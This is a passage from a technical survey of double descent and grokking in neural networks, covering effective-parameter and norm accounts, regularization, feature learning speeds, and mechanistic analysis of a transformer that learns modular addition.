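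When they plotted test error against this number, calculated on test inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped again. The choice of inputs matters because a linear model past the threshold repeats each label on its training inputs, so the number stays at n however many features there are. On new inputs, the number falls as features are added. In the table's example, it drops from about 2,000 with 220 features to 22 with 2,000 features.

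These figures are 200 times the entries in the "error from noise" column because, when the weights do not depend on the labels, as in linear regression, the effective number of parameters on test inputs equals the error from noise multiplied by n/σ². Although it can be calculated without test labels, this number is a rescaled part of the test error, not a separate cause of it. It also does not determine the whole error, since the models with 100 and 400 features both have about 200 effective parameters but have errors of 1.0 and 3.5.

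*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* extends this measure to deep networks, using a linear approximation of each training step, and finds the same effect. So the measure applies more widely than the two-axes argument. But it describes how a trained network uses its training labels without explaining why widening the network changes this.

Another candidate is effective dimensionality, which counts how many directions in parameter space the data pin down. Its formula is

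λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …,

where each λ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction and α is a constant. A direction counts as almost 1 if λ is much larger than α and almost 0 if it is much smaller. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that this number rises and falls with test loss as ResNet18 networks widen. In those experiments, on a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the peak was clear in the loss but missing from the error rate, so the choice of metric matters here as well.

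Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall past the threshold. The algebra supports this objection, since adding a feature can increase the λs but never reduce them, so the sum cannot fall unless α or the scale of the features also changes. The objection doesn't apply to deep networks, where the λs depend on the trained weights. But a measure that works only for networks cannot show that double descent has the same explanation in both cases.

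### Norm as the axis

The norm of the coefficients also peaks at the threshold, so it is a natural replacement for the number of parameters. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the relation between norm and test error for linear regression and random-feature models. Random-feature models are the type of two-layer network that Belkin and colleagues used on handwritten digits.

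Error shows no double descent when plotted against the norm. In random-feature models, the curve is U-shaped before the threshold. Past the threshold, adding features reduces both the norm and the error, so the curve turns back and forms a second branch. This branch is nearly straight when there is little regularization. Two models with the same norm can therefore have different errors, and the larger model has the lower error. Simulations with 100 examples matched these predictions.

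The norm cannot fully replace the number of parameters, because there are two branches and the norm alone doesn't show which side of the threshold a model is on. Which branch has the lower error also varies. In the regression example in the table, the formulas of Hastie and colleagues give the same squared norm of 6 for a model with 100 features and an error of 1.0 as for one with about 280 features and an error of 3.9, so there the smaller model is better. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the norm is the best measure of complexity, and their theory does not cover networks that learn their features.

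### A soft preference for simple solutions

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson makes the broader claim that double descent fits decades-old theories of generalization. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, meaning that a model can represent very complicated solutions but tends toward simple ones that fit the data equally well. For example, a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ can fit almost anything, but if training penalizes the higher powers more heavily, the polynomial will still fit a straight line to points that lie on a line.

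On this account, a network at the threshold has few ways to fit its data. A larger network has many, and the share that are flat grows with the network's size. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Training a larger network is therefore more likely to end in a flat solution, and flat solutions tend to be simpler in the sense that a computer can store them in a smaller file. Wilson cites as support experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as normally trained ones, so the preference for simple solutions does not have to come from SGD.

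The older theories turn file size into a guarantee. If a network compresses to C bits and n training examples are drawn independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. At 1,000 bits, the gap is at most 8 points. Such bounds can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

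He also cites calculations in which the guarantee improves during the second descent, because the larger networks have similar training errors but compress better. These calculations provide evidence from deep networks, which neither Curth and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues do. Anyone can measure file size without test data, so the account avoids the circularity of calling a solution simple because it generalizes.

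This explanation is less specific than the others, however. A guarantee limits how large the error can be, so a weak one at the threshold is compatible with either a high or a low error. The formula does not give the network size at which error will peak, and a researcher can apply it only after training the network. But the same principle covers double descent, the success of very large networks and benign overfitting, in which a network fits mislabelled examples exactly and still predicts well. By Friedman's count that is a gain, although part of the puzzle is now why larger networks have a stronger preference for compressible solutions, which Wilson calls an open question.

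### Removing the peak with regularization

If amplified noise causes the peak, then limiting the amplification should remove it. A ridge penalty adds λ times the squared norm of the coefficients to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. In the example with one feature and one training example, the fitted coefficient becomes

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1² + λ).

With λ = 0.1 this is 0.64, which is off by about 1.4 instead of 5. The penalty stops the fit from dividing by a tiny number, but it also shrinks the signal. The last column of the table shows that the penalty reduces the error at the threshold from unlimited to 1.8, and no peak remains.

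Nakkiran and colleagues proved a more general result for models that receive the input through a random projection onto fewer dimensions. If each model gets the best penalty for its size, the expected test error never rises as the models grow. This holds for any number of examples and any true linear relation, provided the inputs vary equally in all directions. But they also found an artificial case, with one feature much noisier than the other, where a second training example slightly raised the error even with the best penalty.

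They then tested the idea on networks. In random-feature models trained on 500 pictures of clothing, the peak appeared with weak regularization and disappeared with the best regularization strength. They also trained five-layer convolutional image classifiers for a million steps at many widths and several strengths of weight decay. The test error had a peak when weight decay was too low, but was "largely monotonic" with the best value at each width. No single value was best for every width, so using one value throughout may produce a peak that tuning would remove.

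Hastie and colleagues found that the best ridge penalty always beats the smallest-norm solution when the features vary equally and independently. Cross-validation, which tests each penalty on examples held out from training, does about as well as the best penalty and doesn't require knowing the true coefficients. But when many features reflect a few hidden quantities, the best penalty shrinks to zero in very large models, because the extra features already have the same effect as the penalty.

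This intervention is convincing for linear regression, where the equations show how the penalty acts. In a deep network, weight decay also changes training, so the result is weaker evidence for any particular cause. The intervention doesn't help much in choosing between the three reductions, because a penalty lowers the norm, lowers the effective number of parameters, and strengthens the preference for simple solutions. But it does show that the number of parameters alone can't explain the peak.

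### Why large models rarely show the peak

Jeffares and van der Schaar note that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models and image transformers improve with scale. They suggest that regularization, including early stopping and the implicit effects of SGD, may be the reason. Another likely reason is that many language models never get near the threshold. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard recipe of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, usually with a single pass through the data. A model trained this way is unlikely to fit its training text exactly.

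That may change, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. To study what happens when data run short, Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, and loss fell steadily as model size increased across all four sizes. They consider this consistent with the theory of tuned regularization in linear regression.

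The experiment reproduces the remedy for double descent more clearly than double descent itself. Without strong weight decay, loss rose at the largest model size, but ordinary overfitting would also cause that. Four sizes are too few to show whether loss would fall again in a still larger model. The linear regression rule that error peaks when parameters equal examples doesn't help locate a threshold here, because the 600-million-parameter model already had three parameters for every token.

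Kim and colleagues also compared two ways of adding parameters, though not to test the argument of Curth and colleagues. One was to enlarge a single model, and the other was to train several models separately and average their outputs. Their fitted curve predicts that the loss of a single well-regularized model would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. Three averaged models of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than that. As with trees, you can't tell from the total parameter count whether the parameters belong to one large model or several smaller ones.

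Later work confirms how much regularization matters when text is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens and found that tuning, mainly toward much stronger weight decay, cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added another kind of regularization, training the models on text with randomly hidden tokens as well. This lowered the loss further at every size, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest. Larger models should gain more if they have more capacity to fit chance patterns in the data.

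The peak still appears in some modern systems. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports it in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For language models, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating a small fraction of the training data kept test loss from falling steadily. They described the damage as a loss of effective parameters, but also linked it to changes in the attention heads that copy repeated sequences, a mechanism with no counterpart in linear regression.

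## Checking a shared description, with grokking and double descent as the case

Davies and colleagues argue that grokking and epoch-wise double descent are "instances of the same underlying learning dynamics". To support this, they built a small mathematical model that treats a network as a set of patterns, such as a memorized list of examples or a general rule.

### A model with two patterns

In this model, pattern i classifies a training example correctly at step t with probability

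pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))).

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero to a ceiling, γ. It reaches half the ceiling at step b, and α sets how steeply it rises. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does, so training accuracy is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ).

Each pattern also has a number g between 0 and 1 that measures how well it works on new data. When several patterns fit an example, the model averages their values of g, and test accuracy is the average over all combinations of patterns that might fit. One pattern can be "preferred", meaning that only its g counts wherever it fits. The preference represents the network's bias toward some solutions over others.

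Two patterns are enough for grokking. Suppose a memorizing pattern has b = 10 and g = 0, a preferred general pattern has b = 50 and g = 1, and both have γ = 1 and α = 1.

| Step | Memorizing pattern | General pattern | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
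| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Test accuracy trails training accuracy by 40 steps because 50 minus 10 is 40. Changing the 50 to 5,000 makes the delay 4,990 steps, and changing it to 11 makes the delay one step. The model takes the delay as an input, so it can't explain why the delay is long.

The eventual success is also an input, because without the preference both patterns would fit every example at step 60, their values of g would average 0.5, and test accuracy would stay at 50%. Davies and colleagues call α the learning speed, but here it is the same for both patterns, so the delay depends only on when each pattern appears.

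Adding a quick rule of thumb gives double descent. In one example, the rule appears at step 5, has a ceiling of 60% of the data and has g = 1. The memorizing pattern appears at step 20, and the general pattern appears at step 50 with a ceiling of 80%. Test accuracy is about 60% at step 12, 30% at step 35 and 86% at step 60. Setting the rule's ceiling to 0 and the general pattern's to 100% gives grokking again.

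So one set of equations can produce both curves, but it rules out very little except a fall in training accuracy, which can't happen because none of the pᵢ can fall. With three patterns, the equations have twelve adjustable numbers, and fitting them to a grokking run doesn't determine any of their values for a double descent run. By Myrvold's standard, being able to fit both curves is not enough to unify grokking and double descent.

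### An early bump and an effect of size

Davies and colleagues also ran experiments on division modulo 97 and found that test accuracy rises slightly above chance early in training, then dips. They traced the bump to an easy rule, that zero divided by anything is zero. Of the 9,312 equations in the full table, 96 have zero as the numerator. If half the table is held out for testing, the rule gives about 48 right answers and guessing on the rest gives about 48 more. The measured peak was 96 correct answers, or about 2% of the test equations, compared with 1% for guessing alone.

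Accuracy on the other equations then fell below chance. For a given divisor, each answer occurs only once in the table, so a network that has memorized the answer to one equation will be wrong if it gives the same answer to another equation with that divisor.

This weakens one of Power and colleagues' reasons for separating grokking from double descent, which was that accuracy never dipped. It does dip, though this is easy to miss unless accuracy is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The bump was already visible in Power and colleagues' curves, so it was not a new prediction. But the count of 96 is a good check on the proposed cause. It supports the idea that networks learn an easy rule first, even if the S-shaped curves were wrong.

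The paper's second claim is that model size can play the same role as training time, so grokking should also appear as networks get larger. Davies and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each, varying the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol. As the networks widened, training accuracy became nearly perfect well before test accuracy rose. Test loss fell, climbed steeply around the width at which the network could fit its data, and fell again. Nobody had demonstrated this "model-wise grokking" before.

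### Bricks and rocks

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope criticized the paper in a 2023 review of work on grokking. He thought the size result had a simpler explanation, since larger models generally learn faster and generalize better than smaller ones trained for the same number of steps. He also argued that "different speeds" explains nothing, because it doesn't account for why some patterns take longer to learn. He compared it to explaining a brick's fall by the brick's natural tendency to move toward the ground.

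One of the paper's authors replied that the first point seemed right and that nothing in the paper contradicted it. On the second, the author said the aim was to describe grokking and double descent as the same thing, and compared this to noticing that bricks fall and rocks fall, and concluding that objects fall.

Pope's first point weakens the evidence. After 400,000 steps, a narrow network may not yet have reached its late rise in test accuracy. If so, longer training should make the rise appear in narrower networks, even without a special correspondence between size and time. His explanation doesn't account for the increase in test loss at intermediate widths, but ordinary overfitting might.

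On the second point, both sides are partly right. "Objects fall" is better than two separate laws because we can use it to predict what a hammer will do. We can make that prediction because we can recognize a hammer as an object before dropping it. In the pattern model, we can find out that a pattern is slow only by watching the network learn it late, so Pope's complaint is fair. The description would be more informative if researchers could identify the slow patterns in advance, or if changing how fast the network learns them altered both phenomena as the description implies.

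Pope also worried, in a passage Jeffares and van der Schaar cite, that results from the very simple tasks used to study grokking may not carry over to realistic training. This concern about scope applies less to the earlier work on epoch-wise double descent because it used image classifiers.

### What makes a feature slow to learn

*Deep Double Descent* had explained epoch-wise double descent by effective model complexity, the number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this number, as does a larger network, and the paper predicted that test error would peak when effective model complexity was close to the number of training examples.

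Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed a different cause and derived it for linear regression with many more examples than features. Each feature i contributes to the test error after t steps by about

Uᵢ(t) = σᵢ²θᵢ²(1 − ησᵢ²)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ)²,

where σᵢ² is the feature's variance, θᵢ is its true coefficient, η is the step size, σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples. The first term is signal the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks. The second is noise the model has fitted, and it grows. Their sum is U-shaped, and features with a larger variance reach the bottom sooner.

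One of their examples has a fast feature (σ₁ = 1, θ₁ = 1.5) and a slow one (σ₂ = 0.15, θ₂ = 10), with η = 0.05. The table uses this example, with the noise term σ²/n set to 2 to make the hump easy to see. It leaves out the constant σ², which no model can remove.

| Step | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total | Total if the slow feature's step size is 2.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
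| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 2.13 |
| 80 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 3.83 | 3.87 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 4.00 |

The total error falls, rises and falls again because it is the sum of two U-shaped curves that reach their low points at different steps. After step 670 it rises once more, as the model fits noise through the slow feature too. Raising the slow feature's step size to 2.22 puts both low points at about the same step. The hump disappears, and the lowest error drops from 3.06 to 2.13 if training stops early.

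Here the speeds are no longer arbitrary, because anyone can measure the features' variances before training. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion with another linear model, in which slow features start to fit as the fast ones overfit. *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) bases its two-timescale account on the mathematics of systems in which some quantities change much faster than others.

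Heckel and Yilmaz then tested the idea on a five-layer convolutional network, trained on small photographs with 20% of the labels randomized. A calculation on the untrained network indicated that its last layer would learn faster than the others. When they gave that layer a smaller step size, epoch-wise double descent disappeared and the best test error improved. Slowing the later half of ResNet-18 also eliminated double descent. These interventions are good evidence, and Heckel and Yilmaz had identified the fast layer in the first network beforehand. However, changing a layer's step size can also change which solution the network reaches.

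Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, added a role for noise. In their linear model, label noise affects only the fast features, while the slow ones are clean and informative. Double descent then occurs only above a minimum amount of noise, and with much more noise, the first descent reaches a lower test error than the second.

They trained ResNet18 networks of several widths with 0 to 10% of the labels randomized, using ten random seeds per setting. They saw no epoch-wise double descent below 2.5% label noise. At the standard width, the second descent reached a lower error than the first at 2.5 to 5% noise, but a higher error at 10%. Their model also implies that the effect should vanish in very large networks, but they did not observe this disappearance.

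They removed double descent in two ways. First, they kept only the 100 directions, out of 3,072, in which the training images varied most. The networks then generalized less well, as expected if the discarded details were useful but slow to learn. Second, they trained the network normally, then used a formula to set the last layer's weights to approximately what unlimited training of that layer would produce. This removed double descent at every noise level up to 40%, and test error was equal or lower. The result also counts against effective model complexity as an explanation, because the procedure could fit more and more examples without producing a peak.

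The speeds in a one-layer model don't explain everything. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) identifies another possible cause of double descent that appears only when there is a second layer.

These results support the claim that patterns learned at different speeds cause epoch-wise double descent, but they weaken the claim that model size and training time are interchangeable. Heckel and Yilmaz found that the part of test error due to the particular training sample kept growing throughout training, whereas in model-wise double descent it rises and then falls. Their regression model also shows epoch-wise double descent with far fewer features than examples, where no interpolation threshold is involved.

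### Whether the same change affects both

If the two phenomena share a cause, changing it should affect both. Davies and colleagues point to an experiment by Liu, Kitouni and others, who made a small network grok sooner by training its embeddings faster than its later layers. Heckel and Yilmaz had removed double descent with a similar change, slowing the later layers. These results are some evidence for a shared cause, though they come from different networks and tasks.

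Weight decay is a harder case. Davies and colleagues note that it can keep a network from learning slow features in double descent, but makes generalization happen sooner in grokking. They speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorization. The pattern model can fit either effect by assuming that weight decay slows a different pattern in each case, so it would also have fit the opposite results.

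Linear regression better explains the difference. *To Grok Grokking* proves a lower bound on the delay in ridge regression from the training settings, rather than assuming the delay. In the simplest case, the model starts from random coefficients and has to learn to output zero for every input. With more features than examples, some combinations of features never vary in the training data. The data can't correct the coefficients for those combinations, so only weight decay removes them. If fitting the data shrinks the detectable errors by 10% a step and weight decay shrinks the rest by 0.1%, the detectable errors halve about every 7 steps and the rest about every 690.

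A short calculation connects this to double descent. Suppose the data pull a coefficient toward its true value θ with strength s, and weight decay pulls it toward zero with strength λ. The coefficient then settles at

sθ / (s + λ),

at a speed proportional to s + λ. When s is small but not zero, the feature is slow and useful, and weight decay suppresses it. If s equals λ, the coefficient ends at half its true value. When s is zero, there is only a random starting value to get rid of, and doubling λ roughly halves the wait. The same formula therefore gives both effects of weight decay, and tells us which to expect from a quantity we can measure in the data. This is the kind of content the pattern model lacks, although networks that learn their own features may not follow the formula.

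### Competing circuits and the size of the network

Huang and colleagues describe the competition between memorizing and generalizing with two measurable quantities. Memorization capacity is the number of randomly labelled examples a network can learn, which grows with the network's size. The critical dataset size, above which generalizing becomes the more efficient solution, shrinks as networks get larger.

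The two curves cross when plotted against network size. If there are fewer training examples than at the crossing, networks in some range of sizes can memorize every example but have too little data to favour the general solution. Validation accuracy should therefore rise, fall and rise again as network size increases. With more examples than at the crossing, it should only rise.

They tested this on addition modulo 113, with 15 network widths and 11 seeds for each. With 2,600 training examples, validation accuracy dropped to zero at widths of 24 to 40 and then began to recover. The dip was milder with 3,000 examples and absent with 4,000 or 5,000. This test wasn't fully independent, because they had estimated the critical sizes from the same task, using some of the same widths and amounts of data.

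Their second, riskier prediction was that a harder rule would deepen the dip, because it should raise the critical dataset size without changing how much a network can memorize. They switched to (a + b)² modulo 113, kept 3,000 examples, and found that validation accuracy fell to zero at a width of 24.

Huang and colleagues also saw model-wise grokking, but only with the smaller training sets. Their results are a problem for Pope's simpler explanation, because if larger networks always generalized better, accuracy would not collapse at middle widths. But a run that ended with zero validation accuracy might have generalized with more training, since Power and colleagues had found that such delays grow steeply as data become scarce.

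The account makes double descent and grokking depend on the same measurable curves, which the pattern model doesn't do. But the double descent in these experiments is model-wise and occurs in arithmetic with correct labels. The experiments don't show that the same competition causes epoch-wise double descent in image classifiers, where the effect usually depends on wrong labels. Huang and colleagues regard the proposed correspondence between model size and training time as unverified.

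### Effective parameters during training

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* offers another way to measure the shared description, using the gap in effective parameters between training and test inputs.

The paper checks this on two kinds of grokking that seem to conflict. In a polynomial regression task from Kumar and colleagues, the weight norm grows late in training, while in Liu and colleagues' example with handwritten digits it shrinks. The effective parameters diverge in both, and settings that delay generalization also delay the divergence. Because the calculation doesn't use test labels, a network could turn out to generalize late without any divergence, which would show that the description is wrong.

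The researchers lowered the learning rate in the digits experiment to keep the method's linear approximation accurate, but this made the grokking look less extreme. As with double descent, the measure doesn't explain the change it tracks.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, likewise look for a measurement that goes with the late improvement. They propose that networks first fit their data and then discard irrelevant details. In transformers learning modular division and permutations, the second descent in test error began at about the step where a hidden layer held the most information about its inputs. That grokking and the second descent coincide is not much evidence, since both curves come from the same network's answers to the same test questions. The information measure is a more independent check, but it is still a correlation.

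### Evidence from 2026

Three papers from 2026 look more closely at what happens during the delay. The first, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained plain networks with three, five and seven layers on photographs with 30% of the labels wrong. The seven-layer network learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs, then learned the wrong labels while test loss rose. From about epoch 7,000, test loss fell again, even though the network had fitted the wrong labels well.

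The smaller networks also learned the correct labels first and ended up fitting the wrong ones about as well, but their error had no second descent, so the order of learning isn't enough to produce one. The paper argues that differences in speed cannot explain how a network generalizes well while fitting wrong labels perfectly. This claim is too strong for linear regression, where the total error in the earlier table falls after step 80 even though the fast feature has fitted its noise. But it is a fair objection to the pattern model, which handles the problem by assuming that the general pattern is preferred.

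The paper proposes that the network sends correctly and wrongly labelled images along different internal paths. As evidence, it reports that the average activity for the two groups grew less alike in the deeper layers. A single unit with unusually large activity also appeared around the start of the second descent. The five-layer network separated the two groups about as well without a second descent, so separation isn't enough to produce one. Silencing the large unit would test its role more directly.

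In May, Chou and colleagues measured the two speeds directly, treating the last layer separately from the encoder that feeds it. They judged the encoder by projecting its representations onto random directions and counting how many directions were needed to keep the classes separable, where fewer is better. On modular addition, permutations and a task about whether a few bits contain an odd number of ones, between 5 and 50% of the encoder's total improvement on test inputs came before test accuracy rose. Meanwhile, the last layer's updates favoured the training examples much more than in comparable runs that did not grok.

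This gives "slow pattern" a meaning that doesn't depend on the test curve. It also conflicts with the two-pattern model, in which test accuracy equals the strength of the general pattern and so must rise whenever that pattern strengthens.

A smaller example poses another difficulty for the pattern model. Pranjić, Roth and Tutschku (2026), in *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks*, trained a circuit of two quantum bits to separate points in two rings. Training error dropped below 0.1 by epoch 184, but test error stayed near 0.3 until about epoch 3,400 and fell below 0.1 only at epoch 5,477. Test error then reached zero, but later rose again as the weights grew. In the pattern model, a preferred pattern that classifies everything correctly remains dominant permanently, so test error should not rise again. However, the test points lay very close to the boundary between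 the rings, so a small drift was enough to misclassify them.

Chou and colleagues found a different process in the handwritten-digits example of grokking, where the encoder got worse before test accuracy rose. The original experimenters had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, the delay in test accuracy disappeared. The encoder also got worse during epoch-wise double descent with wrong labels, and both the damage and the double descent disappeared when the labels were correct.

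By these measurements, grokking on handwritten digits resembles double descent with wrong labels more than it resembles grokking on arithmetic. A description that fits all three curves may therefore be grouping different processes because their curves have similar shapes.

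## Checking a mechanism, with grokking circuits as the case

The pattern model of Davies and colleagues represents the slow, general pattern only as a curve. For one task, researchers have identified that pattern by looking inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all of these correctly, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. They then reverse-engineered the network, working out its algorithm from its weights and the values its units compute.

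### Addition as rotation

The network treats numbers as angles and adds them, much as people add hours on a clock face. With a modulus of 7, each number is a seventh of a turn (51.4°) further round than the last. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. They add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is correct, because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

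The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/P, P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. At a higher frequency, successive numbers are further apart on the circle. The middle of the network combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and

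sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

In the example, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°.

The final weights then compare the result with every possible answer c. Each answer gets a logit, a score that the network later converts into a probability. The logit is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for the others. But an answer close to the right one on the circle scores almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. The table shows this for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

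| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency is much less reliable. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two together rule it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

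### Deleting parts of the trained network

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the formula's parts inside the network. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with these fitted combinations, the loss rose by only 3%.

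They also ran ablations, deleting part of the network to see what changes. Only ten directions in the neurons' combined activity should matter, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

| What the network kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

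Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions makes the network worse than guessing. Deleting everything except those directions slightly improves the network, presumably because the rest was mostly noise. These interventions are strong evidence about what the trained network computes.

Nanda and colleagues also found versions of the algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalized, including two-layer transformers and networks for moduli of 53 and 109. Four more training runs with different random seeds gave networks that each used three or four frequencies, though not the same ones.

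### Progress before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was already present earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden improvement and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss computed with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing those frequencies from the logits. A network that has only memorized its examples barely depends on them, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the general circuit.

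| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network builds the general circuit while test loss barely changes. The circuit already works by this stage, but the memorized answers interfere with it on new sums. Test loss drops when weight decay removes the memorized part. The sudden change in test performance is the end of a gradual process, which an experimenter can verify by ablation at any point in training.

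Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only after training, because they took the key frequencies from the finished network. They note that someone could instead calculate excluded loss for all 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value. Even this requires knowing the algorithm, and they say they still could not predict when test loss would drop.

### Why the network switches circuits

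The three phases describe the switch but don't fully explain it. Once a network answers every training example correctly, nothing seems to push it to form a second circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023).

Training loss never quite reaches zero, so a network that gets every answer right can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, and weight decay shrinks weights. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient, the network can reduce the sum of its loss and its weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

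The explanation needs three ingredients: the network has both a circuit that generalizes and one that only memorizes, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues combined these in a simulation where each circuit was a fixed table of answers and training changed only how strongly each table counted. The simulation showed grokking when all three were present. Test loss never fell when they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, and it fell along with training loss when they made both circuits equally fast to learn.

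The simulation has a simple mathematical form. Let g and m be the amounts that the general and memorizing circuits add to the right answer's logit on training examples, and let G and M be the weight norms they need to add one unit each. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2 to the power κ, so the weight penalty is proportional to

(g^(1/κ) × G)² + (m^(1/κ) × M)².

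Training loss depends only on the total, g + m, so the network can exchange one circuit for the other without changing its training answers. If κ is below 2, the penalty for a given total is smallest when

g / m = (M / G)^(2κ / (2 − κ)).

In the simulation, κ was 1.2, which makes the exponent 3, and M was twice G, so the general circuit should end up 8 times as strong as the memorizing one. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes over completely.

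### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that the general circuit is more efficient because it uses the same weights for every sum, so its norm doesn't grow with the number of examples. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs a larger norm as the training set grows. With few examples, the memorizing circuit probably needs a smaller norm than the general one. The two norms must be equal at some training set size, which they call the critical dataset size. The table applies the formula with κ = 1.2.

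| Norm of memorizing circuit relative to general circuit | General circuit's share of the combined output |
|---|---|
| 2 (large training set) | 89% |
| 1.26 | 67% |
| 1 (critical size) | 50% |
| 0.5 (small training set) | 11% |

Two predictions follow. First, if a network that has already grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, it should return to memorizing and lose its test accuracy, because memorizing now incurs the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Second, stronger weight decay should speed up the change but leave the final accuracy the same, because its strength multiplies the whole penalty and so cancels out of the ratio.

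The other prediction concerns a new network trained on a dataset close to the critical size. Neither circuit has much advantage there, so the network may keep both. Test accuracy would then rise late, as in grokking, but stop partway, a pattern called semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it, because the network should keep only one circuit if κ is 2 or more.

### Tests of the predictions

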